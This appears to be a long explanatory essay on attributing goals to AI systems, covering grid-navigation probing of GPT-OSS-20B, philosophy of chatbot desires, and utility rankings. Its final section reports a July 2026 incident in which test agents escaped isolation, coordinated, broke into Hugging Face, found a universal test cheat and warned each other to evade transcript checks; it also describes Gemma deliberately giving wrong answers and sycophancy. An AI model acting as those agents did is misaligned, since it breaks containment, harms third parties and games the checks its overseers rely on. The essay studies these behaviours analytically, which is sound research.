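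The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. A model that was equally careless on both would get a perfect score, because its carelessness would lower the estimate of its ability. The method also measures only pursuit of the assigned goal. If developers had trained a model to finish quickly, taking a single hasty measurement might serve that goal but make the tower worse. A low score is therefore evidence that the model didn't use its full ability, but it doesn't show whether the model was pursuing another goal or pursuing this one weakly.

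### Finding the way through a grid

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (February 2026) studies a single model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The model received a grid written out as text, with symbols for the walls, the open squares, the agent's position and a target square, G, along with an instruction to reach G in as few steps as possible. It chose one move at a time.

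In an earlier version, fog hid the squares the agent had not come near. The model ran into walls and headed for dead ends it had already found, and a stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, also returned to known dead ends. The researchers decided that these failures of ability would obscure evidence about goals, so they let the model see the whole grid.

*Introducing Project Telos* also attributes goals instead of reward functions, which assign a number to each outcome or step. It points out that many reward functions can correspond to one goal. For example, an agent that loses one point per step will take the same shortest route to G whether it gains 10 points or 100 there. Asking only about the goal also avoids assuming that the agent is perfectly rational.

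The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open floors to mazes without loops. For each combination of size and wall density, the researchers made ten grids and ran the agent ten times on each. They compared its moves with those on a shortest path. All its moves were optimal in open grids, but only 66.6 per cent were in the densest mazes. The perfect record in open grids would be hard to explain if the agent were not heading for G, and limited ability would produce a decline as the mazes get harder.

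The researchers then reflected each grid, rotated it, transposed it (exchanging rows and columns), or swapped the agent's starting square with the target. These changes don't affect the length of the shortest path. The researchers found no significant difference in the agent's performance across 300 pairs of grids. This counts against the agent following a rule such as "go up and right", which would succeed in some grids and fail in their mirror images.

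Other grids contained a key. When the agent needed the key to open a door on the way to G, it fetched the key and reached G every time. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. In a third layout, two equally short routes led to G and a useless key lay on one of them. The agent collected the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached G in 71.4 per cent of runs, compared with 75.5 per cent in the same grid without a key.

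The agent that hoarded keys in the game with chests had earned rewards in mazes where keys were scarce. Nobody had trained GPT-OSS-20B on these grids, and the researchers suggest that it had learned from text to associate keys with progress in games. The first result with the useless key is stronger evidence of this than the second, because an agent might favour one of two routes for some other reason. We would need to compare the 67.3 per cent with how often the agent would take that route without the key.

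### Reading a map from the model's activity

A *probe* is a small model trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. The researchers recorded activity in a middle layer of GPT-OSS-20B just before the model began to reason about its move. They gave a probe this record and the coordinates of one square, and trained it to classify the square as agent, target, wall or open floor. They could then reconstruct a whole map by applying the probe to every square.

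The probe classified about 70 per cent of squares correctly, and 75.7 per cent in 11 × 11 grids. It found the target square between 83 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the size of the grid, but it also labelled neighbouring squares as the target. Its best guess was on average less than two squares from the target, even in the largest grids. It was much less reliable at identifying walls.

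A simpler, linear probe got only 39.1 per cent of squares right in the 11 × 11 grids. The researchers infer that the model encodes the map in a non-linear way. But a linear probe only adds up its weighted inputs, so it can hardly use the model's activity to determine which coordinates hold the target. Its low accuracy may therefore reflect how the researchers set up the probing task as much as how the model encodes the map.

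After the model had reasoned about its move, the probe's overall accuracy in reading the map fell from 75 to 60 per cent, but the next move became easier to read. A different kind of probe, which predicted the agent's next ten moves at once, got the first one right 41.5 per cent of the time before reasoning and 66.5 per cent afterwards. Before reasoning, it got the first five moves all right in 7.3 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.1 per cent for random guessing. Random guessing is easy to beat, however, because a path often continues in the same direction for several squares. The improvement after reasoning is unsurprising, since by then the model has usually settled on a move in words.

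The researchers used the map to test whether the agent's mistakes came from wrong information. Suppose G is directly above the agent, but the map decoded from the model's activity puts it one column further left. Moving left is a mistake in the real grid but sensible on the decoded map. The table shows how often the agent's moves were on a shortest path in the real grid and on the decoded map. The last column gives the share of mistakes in the real grid that were correct moves on the decoded map.

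| Grid | Optimal in the real grid | Optimal on the decoded map | Mistakes the map would justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 9 × 9 | 95.2% | 88.2% | 42.4% |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4% | 78.5% | 64.5% |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |

On average, 57.9 per cent of the mistakes would be justified if the decoded map were accurate. The researchers conclude that many failures came from a vague or inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

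This reading is plausible, but the figure needs a baseline. Where there are few walls, two of the four moves usually bring the agent closer to any given square, so many of its mistakes would also look correct on a map with the target in a random place. The real grid also predicted the agent's moves slightly better than the decoded map did. The researchers attribute this to having reduced a blurred region to a single square. When they allowed several candidate positions for the agent and the target, the decoded maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. Some of that gain is automatic, because more moves count as correct when there are more candidates.

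### Whether the model uses the map

A successful probe shows that researchers can work out the target's position from the model's activity, but it doesn't show that the model uses this information to choose its moves. To find out whether it does, they have to change the activity and see whether the moves change.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives an example from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the game and could read from its activity which pieces were on which squares. When researchers changed the activity that corresponded to a black piece on square e4 so that it corresponded to a white one, the network made moves better suited to a white piece, even though the actual board had not changed. This result is much stronger evidence than the readout alone that the network was using its representation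 of the board.

The team that studied GPT-OSS-20B tried something similar, called *activation patching*. They made pairs of 7 × 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the target and shared no correct move. While the model worked on one grid, they replaced some of its activity with activity recorded from the other. Replacing it in a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Replacing it in all layers at once changed the move, but only at the positions in the text that described the grid or came immediately before the answer. In 144 control runs, where the same move was right for both grids, the patch left the move unchanged.

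Neither the failures nor the successes show whether the model uses its map. The failures may occur because the model holds copies of the same information in several layers. As for the successes, replacing everything the model has computed about the grid's text is close to giving it the other grid as input, and replacing everything just before the answer may only swap one finished decision for another.

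Researchers could learn more by changing the agent's internal activity just enough to move the target on the decoded map, without changing the written grid, and then tracking the agent for several moves. If the agent went to the new location, and took a detour when a wall was in the way, the decoded information would be guiding its actions. An equally large change that left the target in place on the map should not affect the agent's route.

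Even this would identify only the state that represents G's location. A separate state might make reaching G the agent's goal. To find it, researchers could compare the model's internal activity under two instructions, "reach G" and "reach K", where K is the key, and then transfer the difference into a run with the instruction "reach G". If they had found the goal-like state, the agent would head for the key from any starting square, while the decoded map stayed the same. This would resemble the devaluation experiments, which changed how much a rat valued sucrose without changing what it had learned about the lever.

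*Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*, a paper from the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference, sets out a general programme of such interventions, meant to apply to simple physical systems, organisms and AI. The programme requires a mechanism to stabilise information about a goal as well as store it. In the grid, researchers could disturb the goal-like state and see whether it recovered within a few moves. They would have to rule out the possibility that it recovered only because the prompt states the objective each time the model chooses a move, since an agent that rereads its goal at every step needs no internal mechanism to preserve it.

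### Attitudes without a verdict on minds

Finding belief-like and goal-like states in a network is part of what Chalmers calls *propositional interpretability*. A proposition is what a sentence such as "the target is in the corner" expresses, and a propositional attitude is a stance towards it, such as believing it or wanting it to be true. Chalmers argues that interpreters need to know more than which concepts are active, because a system in which *kill* and *humans* are both active might be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Interpreters also need to know the system's attitude to the proposition, because a system that represents a war may be registering that one has begun or aiming to start one.

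Chalmers's long-term challenge is to build a "thought logging" system, which would record another system's attitudes as they change. In his simplest example, the log of a chess program contains the goal of winning, a judgement with a confidence of 0.8 that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A log like this would directly show inheritance, in which the program has the second goal because of the first. Chalmers expects the project to take decades.

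Many people deny that AI systems have beliefs or desires because they think these systems lack minds. Chalmers postpones that dispute by using a broader category, *generalised propositional attitudes*, which don't require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat can represent the temperature as 60 degrees and aim at 70. A mouse's map-like representation of places also counts, even though it isn't structured like a sentence. He treats whether any AI system has genuine mental states as a further question, and suspects that some disagreements about it are partly about words.

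Proto-attitudes resemble these generalised attitudes, but the categories differ. Chalmers's category includes ordinary human beliefs, which are too elaborate to count as proto-attitudes. His criteria are also less demanding than those of Bennett, who thinks a thermostat has nothing like a belief or desire. If interventions confirmed that GPT-OSS-20B uses its decoded map, the map would be a good candidate for a proto-attitude that functions partly as a belief does. A state that made G the target would function partly as a desire does, and moves produced by that state and guided by the map would get their goal from the state. So far, there is better evidence for the map than for such a state.

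According to Chalmers, most theories of what an inner state represents rely on the information it carries, on how the system uses it, or on both. Probes test what information a state carries, and interventions test how the system uses it. A probe needs examples with known answers. The researchers could see where the target was in each grid, but nobody has a comparable record of a language model's goals. Chalmers therefore finds it unclear how to extend probing from beliefs to goals.

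A *sparse autoencoder* is a network that breaks down another network's activity into many separate features, most of them inactive at any moment. In Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature was active when the model was being sycophantic. But a model may flatter people without having the goal of flattering them, just as a chess program can bring its queen out early without storing that aim. Models that reason in words sometimes write down their goals, which makes the goals easier to identify, but their written reasoning often leaves things out or misstates why they gave an answer.

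### Defined by behaviour or by structure

If researchers found a goal-like state in GPT-OSS-20B, they could treat it as what makes reaching G the agent's goal, or as evidence of how the agent would behave. Adam Shimi, an AI safety researcher, defended the second view by distinguishing defining goal-directedness from computing it. He argued that the definition should depend only on a system's complete behaviour, meaning what it would do in every possible situation. Nobody can observe all of that, so in practice people have to examine the system's code or internal activity to work out how goal-directed it is.

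His reason was that people mostly want to know about goal-directedness to predict whether an AI system will be safe and useful, and both depend on what it does. If two systems would always act alike, a difference in their inner workings could not make one safer. They should therefore count as equally goal-directed, even if one looks up its answers in an enormous table.

Critics replied that this doesn't follow. Goal-directedness may be a cause of behaviour, and a cause can help predict behaviour without being defined by it. One critic compared it with anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps predict whether he will throw a punch, but he may be angry and do nothing, or pretend to be angry when he isn't. Shimi accepted that his original argument probably failed, but still wanted to give the same verdict on any two systems that behave identically.

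The same critic thought that systems which behave identically for different reasons are too unlike real ones to guide a definition. He pointed to the Go program AlphaGo, where it would be hard to tell from a record of moves whether the full program, which searches through possible games, or its network alone was playing. But knowing how each works helps predict what it will do in positions nobody has seen. Shimi could agree with this, because he counts using such knowledge as computing the answer.

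The two sides would therefore run much the same experiments on the grid agent. Both would have to interpret the results, and *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that any such measure shows only how well a formal model fits a system. This problem is especially serious for Shimi's definition, because even a system's complete behaviour is compatible with many goals. He proposed adopting the intentional stance and giving less credit to trivial goals, such as reaching any state at all, but admitted that he did not know how to choose between two goals that did equally well. On his view, looking inside the system could help decide between them only by revealing a difference in what it would do. Someone who defines goals by structure could say that one of the two was the system's real goal even without such a difference.

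## The chatbot: whether a conversational model wants anything

An observer can compare the moves of an agent in a grid with the shortest path to a square, but a chatbot that only holds conversations produces only text. Suppose a woman shows a chatbot her speech for her sister's wedding and asks for feedback. It replies that the speech is warm and funny, and suggests moving a story about a canoe to the end. If a friend had replied like this, she would assume he wanted to help. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, observes that we would make similar assumptions about any person who wrote what language models write. He asks whether beliefs and desires also motivate the models' replies and, if so, which ones.

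### Two unknowns at once

People can often tell what a dog believes because they already know roughly what it wants. If it waits until the kitchen is empty before going for the sausages, it presumably believes that nobody is watching. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe beliefs, desires and actions as linked, so that knowing two often lets us predict the third. An animal's desires are usually easy to guess, since feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating cover most situations. But researchers don't know what desires a language model has, or whether it has any, so they have to infer both its desires and its beliefs from the same behaviour.

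The chatbot could be praising the speech because it wants to help and believes the speech is good, or equally because it wants to please and believes the speech is dull. Bennett limited such competing explanations by holding an animal's basic desires fairly constant and tying its beliefs to its surroundings. Both are hard to do with a chatbot, because nobody knows which desires to hold constant and its surroundings are mostly text that someone has typed.

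This text can apparently change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini usually kept to this identity unless they gave it convincing contrary evidence or used prompts like those people use to get round a model's safeguards. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first instruction probably changed Gemini's belief about itself, in which case its false answers were honest. But Gemini could still have been obeying an instruction, since "you are Qwen" may be a firmer one than "pretend".

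Prompts from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, had a different effect. One casts the model as a US Secret Service agent, and the President asks about a possible breach at the facility the agent guards. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the agent snapping to attention and hiding his adrenaline, then had him promise that all the documents were secure. These stage directions suggest that the model was writing fiction. When asked to stop role-playing after MASK prompts, Gemini almost always returned to its usual identity.

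People usually settle such questions by looking at what someone does. A man who says he isn't hungry and then eats three sandwiches was probably hungry. Smith and colleagues point out that a purely conversational model has no strong distinction between saying and doing. If the chatbot praises the speech in one conversation and calls it dull in another, an observer has two conflicting statements and no separate action to compare them with. Models that write code or use other tools may be easier to interpret, because their actions can contradict their words.

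A reply can mislead someone without being an attempt to mislead her. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may have learned only that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that is some evidence that it takes no account of what she believes. A chatbot could likewise have learned to praise whatever people show it without aiming to affect how they feel.

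### Four goals for one reply

At least four goals would explain the reply about the wedding speech: predicting text, being helpful, playing a character and pleasing the user. According to Anthropic, a model first learns to predict how documents such as books, news articles and web conversations continue. People who post a speech online and ask for opinions often get kind words and a suggestion. In a later stage, people or other AI systems rate the model's replies, and training makes highly rated replies more likely. Raters may prefer useful replies or flattering ones, so this stage could produce a model that aims to help users or one that aims to please them.

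Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed in 2023 describing chatbots in terms of role-play. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, this lets people use everyday psychological words without the pitfalls of treating the model as human. An actor playing Hamlet says he wants revenge, but the desire is Hamlet's. Similarly, the desire to help the woman would belong to the kindly assistant the model is playing.

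The woman's original message can't separate the four goals, but different messages might.

| Candidate goal | Change to the conversation | Reply that would favour this goal |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Put her request after a transcript in which an assistant gives careless, misspelt advice | More careless, misspelt advice |
| Being helpful | Make the speech 25 minutes long and have her say that she loves every word | A clear warning that it is too long |
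| Playing a character | Tell the chatbot that it is a sour theatre critic, then ask it to drop the role | Scorn that ends when the role does |
| Pleasing the user | Show it the same speech twice, once as her own work and once as the work of a rival she dislikes | Praise for her speech and criticism of the rival's |

No single result would be conclusive. If the chatbot doesn't warn her about the length, it may lack information about how long wedding speeches usually are, which someone could check by asking in a separate conversation. A helpful chatbot would also be scornful if she had asked for scorn. She could tell a helper from a role-player by mentioning, while it is still playing the critic, that she has to give the speech in ten minutes and has lost the last page. A helper would stop being scornful and write her an ending.

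Predicting text is the weakest candidate for the chatbot's goal. Smith and colleagues call reducing training loss, the error that training is designed to minimise, an obvious candidate for a model's goal. But they compare it to genetic fitness, which shaped animals even though we wouldn't expect animals to think about it. A chatbot that wanted its predictions to come true would also have a reason to make conversations predictable, for example by repeating one word for ever. So even if the chatbot copies the careless advice, that would show how the network produces its replies, not that it pursues accurate prediction.

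### Libraries and make-believe

Perhaps the chatbot wants nothing, and the reply only passes on the kindness and good sense of the people whose writing it learned from. The psychologist Alison Gopnik calls language models cultural technologies, comparable to libraries and printing presses. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) name this view "bibliotechnism". One objection is that models write new sentences, and nobody had written about this woman's canoe before. Lederman and Mahowald answer that new text can still get its meaning from the human text the model learned from.

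They think it is harder to explain what new names refer to. Suppose the woman asks the chatbot to name the little cove where the canoe capsized. It suggests "Paddler's Regret" and uses the name through the rest of the conversation. No earlier author used those words for that cove, so the name can't get its reference from earlier authors. When a person coins a name, we explain what it refers to by what she intended. We can explain the chatbot's name in the same way if the chatbot has beliefs, desires and intentions.

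Lederman and Mahowald make this conclusion conditional on *interpretationism*, the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if they explain its behaviour well. They add that on this view very simple creatures could have beliefs and desires, and that having them need not require consciousness. A defender of the library view could also reply that the woman fixed what the name refers to when she accepted it. The argument would be stronger if two models coined and used a name for something that no person had discussed with them.

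Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that people engage with chatbots through make-believe. The chatbots' replies have no literal meaning, but people can treat them as meaningful within a kind of game and learn about the real world by playing it. Similarly, when a traveller learns that a town is in the heel of Italy, pretending that the country is a boot helps her find it. On this view, the chatbot wants the wedding to go well only within the game, but the woman still gets a better speech.

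Dennett would ask why pretending that the chatbot wants to help predicts its behaviour so well. A fictionalist can answer that training made its replies resemble those of someone who wants to help. The two could then expect the same next reply and disagree only about whether being predictable in this way is enough for having a desire. If the chatbot stopped giving useful advice whenever the user seemed satisfied, both would have to revise the goal they ascribed, the fictionalist as part of the pretence and Dennett as a fact about the chatbot.

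Whether a chatbot's replies are meaningful is a separate question from whether it wants anything. A man who reads French aloud without understanding it has desires, though he may not mean what the sentences say. Conversely, *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that a system could produce meaningful sentences without any human-like desires, because words are meaningful if a mechanism selects them and they have the right causal history. It also reports that philosophers and linguists disagree about chatbots' intentions. Some deny that chatbots have any, others ascribe to them all the intentions of a full cognitive agent, and some think that a model may intend to use a word without intending to refer to anything.

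### Representing the world and acting on it

Dung and Thormann (2026) call people who explain a model's success by its mental states "inflationists". In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein assess whether language models have beliefs and desires by asking whether they represent the world and have robust dispositions to act.

They are confident that language models have inner representations. They take five conditions for representation from different philosophical theories, including that inner states carry information about the world, that these states help to cause behaviour, and that a process of selection produced them. They argue that language models satisfy all five. Some of their evidence comes from the network that played Othello, in which researchers could read and alter an inner record of the board. Othello has four possible opening moves. When researchers left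 games beginning with one of these moves out of the training data, the network still played such games as successfully as the others, which it can't have done by memorising games.

Goldstein and Levinstein are less sure about action. They use the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition, that to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. A chatbot produces only text, but they allow that writing can be action, because they see no reason why a person who could produce only text should lack desires.

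Goldstein and Levinstein also discuss experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 made higher offers if it had previously played the responder. The GPT-4 version didn't change its offers, but after playing the proposer, it asked for less as the responder. They think this suggests that the model can use game theory. It is weaker evidence of a desire, because playing one role may have made the model fairer, made it more strategic, or added text to its prompt that affected the next answer. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that the evidence about action is inconclusive.

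*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes a case with much clearer goals. Researchers built a simulated town called Smallville, where each inhabitant combines a language model with a file of memories and a written backstory. One backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. This agent went round the town inviting everyone, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. The goal of planning the party explains all these conversations, as the goal of eating explained the fox's stalking, digging and swimming. An experimenter could also delete the goal from the backstory and see whether the invitations stopped. The conversation about the wedding speech provides neither a day's worth of behaviour to explain nor a written goal to delete.

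Under some theories of desire, neither system would want anything, however it behaved. The hedonic theory holds that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case, so a system that can't feel pleasure has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini object that someone could act from duty without taking any pleasure in it. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel includes conscious experience among the dispositions that make up a belief, but allows that a system with only the other dispositions could be a borderline case of believing.

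Researchers disagree about where better evidence will come from. Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, argue that methods for finding belief-like and desire-like states inside a model are too fragile, and that interpreters should start from behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein expect more progress from studying a model's inner workings, because researchers have complete access to them but much less behaviour to study than they have for humans. The two approaches can be combined. Researchers would first use the chatbot's behaviour to find out whether its praise depends on the speech or on the woman's mood, and only then would they know which difference to look for inside the network.

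### Network, character or conversation

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that language models have beliefs and desires. Slightly rewording a question can produce a very different answer, which makes it hard to see a model's outputs as means to one end. One reply is that each conversation produces a separate agent. On this view, if someone asks for a poem on Monday and a game of chess on Tuesday, Tuesday's agent wants to win at chess and has no interest in poetry.

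Goldstein and Harvey Lederman defend a view of this kind, which they call objective interpretationism, in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). They argue that a chatbot has desires if desires are part of the best theory of its behaviour, whether or not it contains structured representations of what it wants. In the same way, geologists accept that tectonic plates exist because plates are part of the best theory of the geological evidence. A chatbot's desires would be as real as any others, but an interpreter should ascribe them to the agent in a particular conversation, and shouldn't expect one set of desires for the whole model.

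Chalmers reaches a similar conclusion in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. He thinks the woman is talking to a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, a virtual entity tied to the thread of the conversation. It is not the model, since the same model is talking to thousands of other people, nor is it a piece of hardware, since a data centre could move her conversation between machines without her noticing.

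A character can persist across many conversations. Suppose a printer company names its chatbot Max and instructs it to recommend the company's own ink. Max recommends this ink to every customer, so the goal of selling it isn't limited to one conversation. The goal also doesn't belong to the network in general, because the same network may be recommending a rival's ink on another website.

Experimenters could separate these possibilities by changing one thing at a time. They could replace the network halfway through the conversation about the wedding speech but keep the transcript. If the new network kept improving the speech, that goal would depend mainly on the conversation. They could also keep the network and start new conversations under different names. If it flattered every user, the tendency to flatter would belong to the network. If Max stopped selling ink when they removed his instructions,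 the instructions had supplied that goal. These answers are compatible, since a network could generally tend to please people while one of its conversations had the goal of finishing a speech.

One risk of ascribing goals to conversations is that an interpreter can announce a new agent whenever the behaviour changes, and so never has to admit that she was wrong. She needs to fix the agent's boundaries beforehand, for instance by saying that it lasts as long as the transcript. If the chatbot then advises the woman to cut the canoe story and, after a trivial rewording of her question, advises her to keep it, the interpreter can't attribute the change to a new agent.

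Goldstein and Levinstein's other reply is that the instability is only apparent. The model may have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people because it doesn't always say what it believes. This would explain why it praises a speech to the author and criticises it to her rival. It wouldn't explain answers that change with details no user cares about, such as which of two speeches comes first or whether there is an extra space. An interpreter could suppose that the model believes users like extra spaces, but she would be inventing that belief so that she could keep attributing the goal.

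### Consistent choices between outcomes

One way to look for stable desires is to have a model make many choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked language models which of two possible outcomes they preferred. They then fitted a utility function to the answers, much as Brown and Young gave scores to the shapes that their agents chose in mazes. Larger models chose more consistently, and a single ranking described their choices better than it did those of smaller models. Some of the rankings were probably not what any developer wanted. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it valued the lives of people in some countries more than those of people in others.

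Consistency of this kind needs an explanation. Suppose a model tossed a coin for each choice between tea and coffee, coffee and cocoa, and tea and cocoa. Two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular, such as tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa, and cocoa over tea. A quarter of such triples would therefore be circular by chance. If a model produces far fewer, something other than chance must be ordering its answers.

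A consistent ranking of outcomes need not be a desire. A program that sorts words alphabetically will always put "cocoa", "coffee" and "tea" in that order, but it doesn't want any of them. A language model might similarly rank outcomes by how favourably people write about them. The ranking would be a real and stable feature of the model, and could affect its advice, even if the model never acted to bring about the outcomes it ranked highest.

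The form of the questions can also create apparent preferences. A model that must choose one of two options will appear to prefer one even if it has no preference. Researchers can ask each question in both orders and average the answers, but a model that always picks the first option will then look indifferent. Wording can also affect the answers. A plan that saves 200 people out of 600 has the same outcome as one in which 400 of them die. If a model accepts the first description and rejects the second, no ranking of outcomes can account for both answers. People are also inconsistent about such questions, and nobody concludes that they have no desires. The objection is strongest if a model's ranking changes so much with the wording that it doesn't help predict the next answer.

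Even if a model's ranking stayed the same however the questions were worded, it would be based only on the model's answers. The devaluation experiments avoided a similar problem by using what a rat ate to predict how often it would press a lever. Researchers could ask a model which of two charities it would prefer to see funded, then ask it in separate conversations to draft a grant application for each. If it consistently wrote a better application for the charity it had ranked higher, and not because it knew more about that charity, this would be some evidence that the ranking reflects what the model wants.

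### Unity of purpose

The philosopher Nicholas Shea argued in 2025 that an agent's goal-directed processes must show some unity of purpose. A person's pupils narrow in bright light and their skin sweats in the heat. Each process is directed at an outcome, but a collection of such processes would not be enough for agency if nothing brought them together. Okasha gave a related reason for treating a whole animal as an agent. The ant infected with a fluke is an example of how this unity can break down.

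Smith and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B, an open language model from Google, a multiple-choice question about viruses. The prompt claimed that the right answer would help the user make a biological weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma frequently gave a wrong letter and then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. If it was aiming to fool the user, the explanation defeated that aim. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma had tendencies both to refuse and to obey the instruction about the letter, and that the wrong answer was a compromise. They also consider that it may have been trying to deceive the user but couldn't suppress its disclaimer.

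Shea's requirement must allow for conflicting desires, since people have them too. A man who wants to lose weight and also wants a biscuit is still one agent, partly because he can decide to skip the biscuit and then walk home by a route that avoids the bakery. Goldstein and Levinstein report doubts about whether language models bring their tendencies together in this way. Pre-training, later training, the developer's instructions and the user's requests all shape a reply, with no clear hierarchy among the goals they suggest. The philosopher Raphaël Millière argues that current methods of making models behave well produce shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, rather than a capacity to deliberate when norms conflict.

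The case for unity is stronger for coding agents, which divide an objective into subgoals, write and test code, and revise the plan when a test fails. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that a user sets the objective and that each session starts without memories of the last. The objection about who sets the objective seems weak, since an employee can adopt a goal her manager gives her. The lack of memory limits how long the unity can last, but doesn't rule it out during a task.

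A chatbot can show the same sort of unity on a smaller scale. Suppose it suggests ending the speech with the canoe story, and several messages later the woman mentions that her sister nearly drowned that day and hates to hear about it. A system with separate tendencies to sympathise and to polish speeches might say it is sorry and then return a neater draft that still ends with the canoe. A system whose tendencies all served the goal of helping her would withdraw its suggestion without being asked and look for another ending. That would be a good reason to say that it was trying to help her in this conversation, but a much weaker reason to expect the same network to help the next person in a new conversation.

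## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face: working out what the agents were after

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, left a record of their actions over several days, their messages to one another and their written reasoning. Investigators had access to most of this record but still found it hard to say what the agents' goals were.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program to attack through one specified weakness. The agent has to bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in, and under its instructions it fails if it gets the flag any other way. The designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks are impossible, because the specified weakness doesn't allow the attack.

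OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents meant to be isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. An unreleased research model powered about 95 per cent of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol powered the rest. OpenAI's technical report says the agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

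### Answers or the scorer

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. OpenAI likewise reported that agents inferred that the site might host solutions relevant to their tasks. Two investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and judged instead that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand the scorer, the program that decides whether an agent has passed.

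The order of events is the best evidence that the agents wanted more than flags. According to the short summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), they had a universal cheat within four hours, about two days before the break-in. They already had the flags, so an agent that wanted only a flag had no reason to go to Hugging Face.

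The agents kept working because they thought submitting the flag would not be enough to pass. They had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that the scorer would check their transcripts, the logs of what they had done, to see whether they had used the specified weakness. Some warned newcomers not to look at the flag for their own task, in case its appearance in the log disqualified them. METR's understanding is that OpenAI had not set up any such check, so an agent could have passed simply by submitting the flag. The agents' continued work made sense only given their false belief about the scoring.

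"Answers" could also mean worked solutions that used the specified weakness. These would have satisfied the scorer the agents imagined, so the agents could have been searching for such solutions even if they already had the flags. METR's main argument against this motive is that many of the agents were already very confident that their tasks were impossible, which would mean there was no solution to find.

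METR also used an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive expressed | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something turned up | 44 |
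| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

At least 86 of the agents must have expressed both of the first two motives. When the classifier had to choose one main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' records for about 30 per cent. METR warns that these two were often hard to tell apart, since an agent might want to read another agent's attempt in order to learn how the scorer had judged it. The investigators did not have time to check the classifications in detail. Their wording is suitably cautious, and the figures only weakly support the word "mainly".

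### What each goal predicts

The two motives are easier to separate by what an agent would do next.

| Goal | Next step to expect | What the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Get the flag | Submit it and stop | The agents had the flags and kept working |
| Find a worked solution | Look for successful attempts at the same task, and give up if the task is impossible | Many agents looked for other attempts, including some that thought their task was impossible |
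| Understand the scorer | Look for its code or its past verdicts, and lose interest if Hugging Face has neither | Agents looked for both, and activity fell when they found nothing useful |
| Help the other agents | Share discoveries and take risks that bring no benefit to oneself | Agents did both |

An outside shutdown may explain the fall in activity, which weakens it as evidence for the third goal. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack, and METR thinks something outside the agents probably shut them down. One coordinator from the wider message exchange does seem to have lost interest earlier. It had hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents were supposed to attack, and it sent others to look for a link, but they found none. Its record ends soon afterwards,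 though, so it may have run out of its allotted budget. It had also hoped to use any link to replace those programs with easier ones, which is not quite the same as learning about the scorer.

The most informative observation would be whether an agent that had found the scorer's code kept looking for solutions, but no agent is known to have found that code at Hugging Face. An experimenter could test this by giving some agents the code and others a set of worked solutions, then seeing which group still tried to get into Hugging Face. The experimenter could also tell a third group that nothing would check their transcripts. If those agents only wanted to pass, they should submit the flag at once. METR could not have run this experiment on the model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access to it.

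### Passing the test or solving the task

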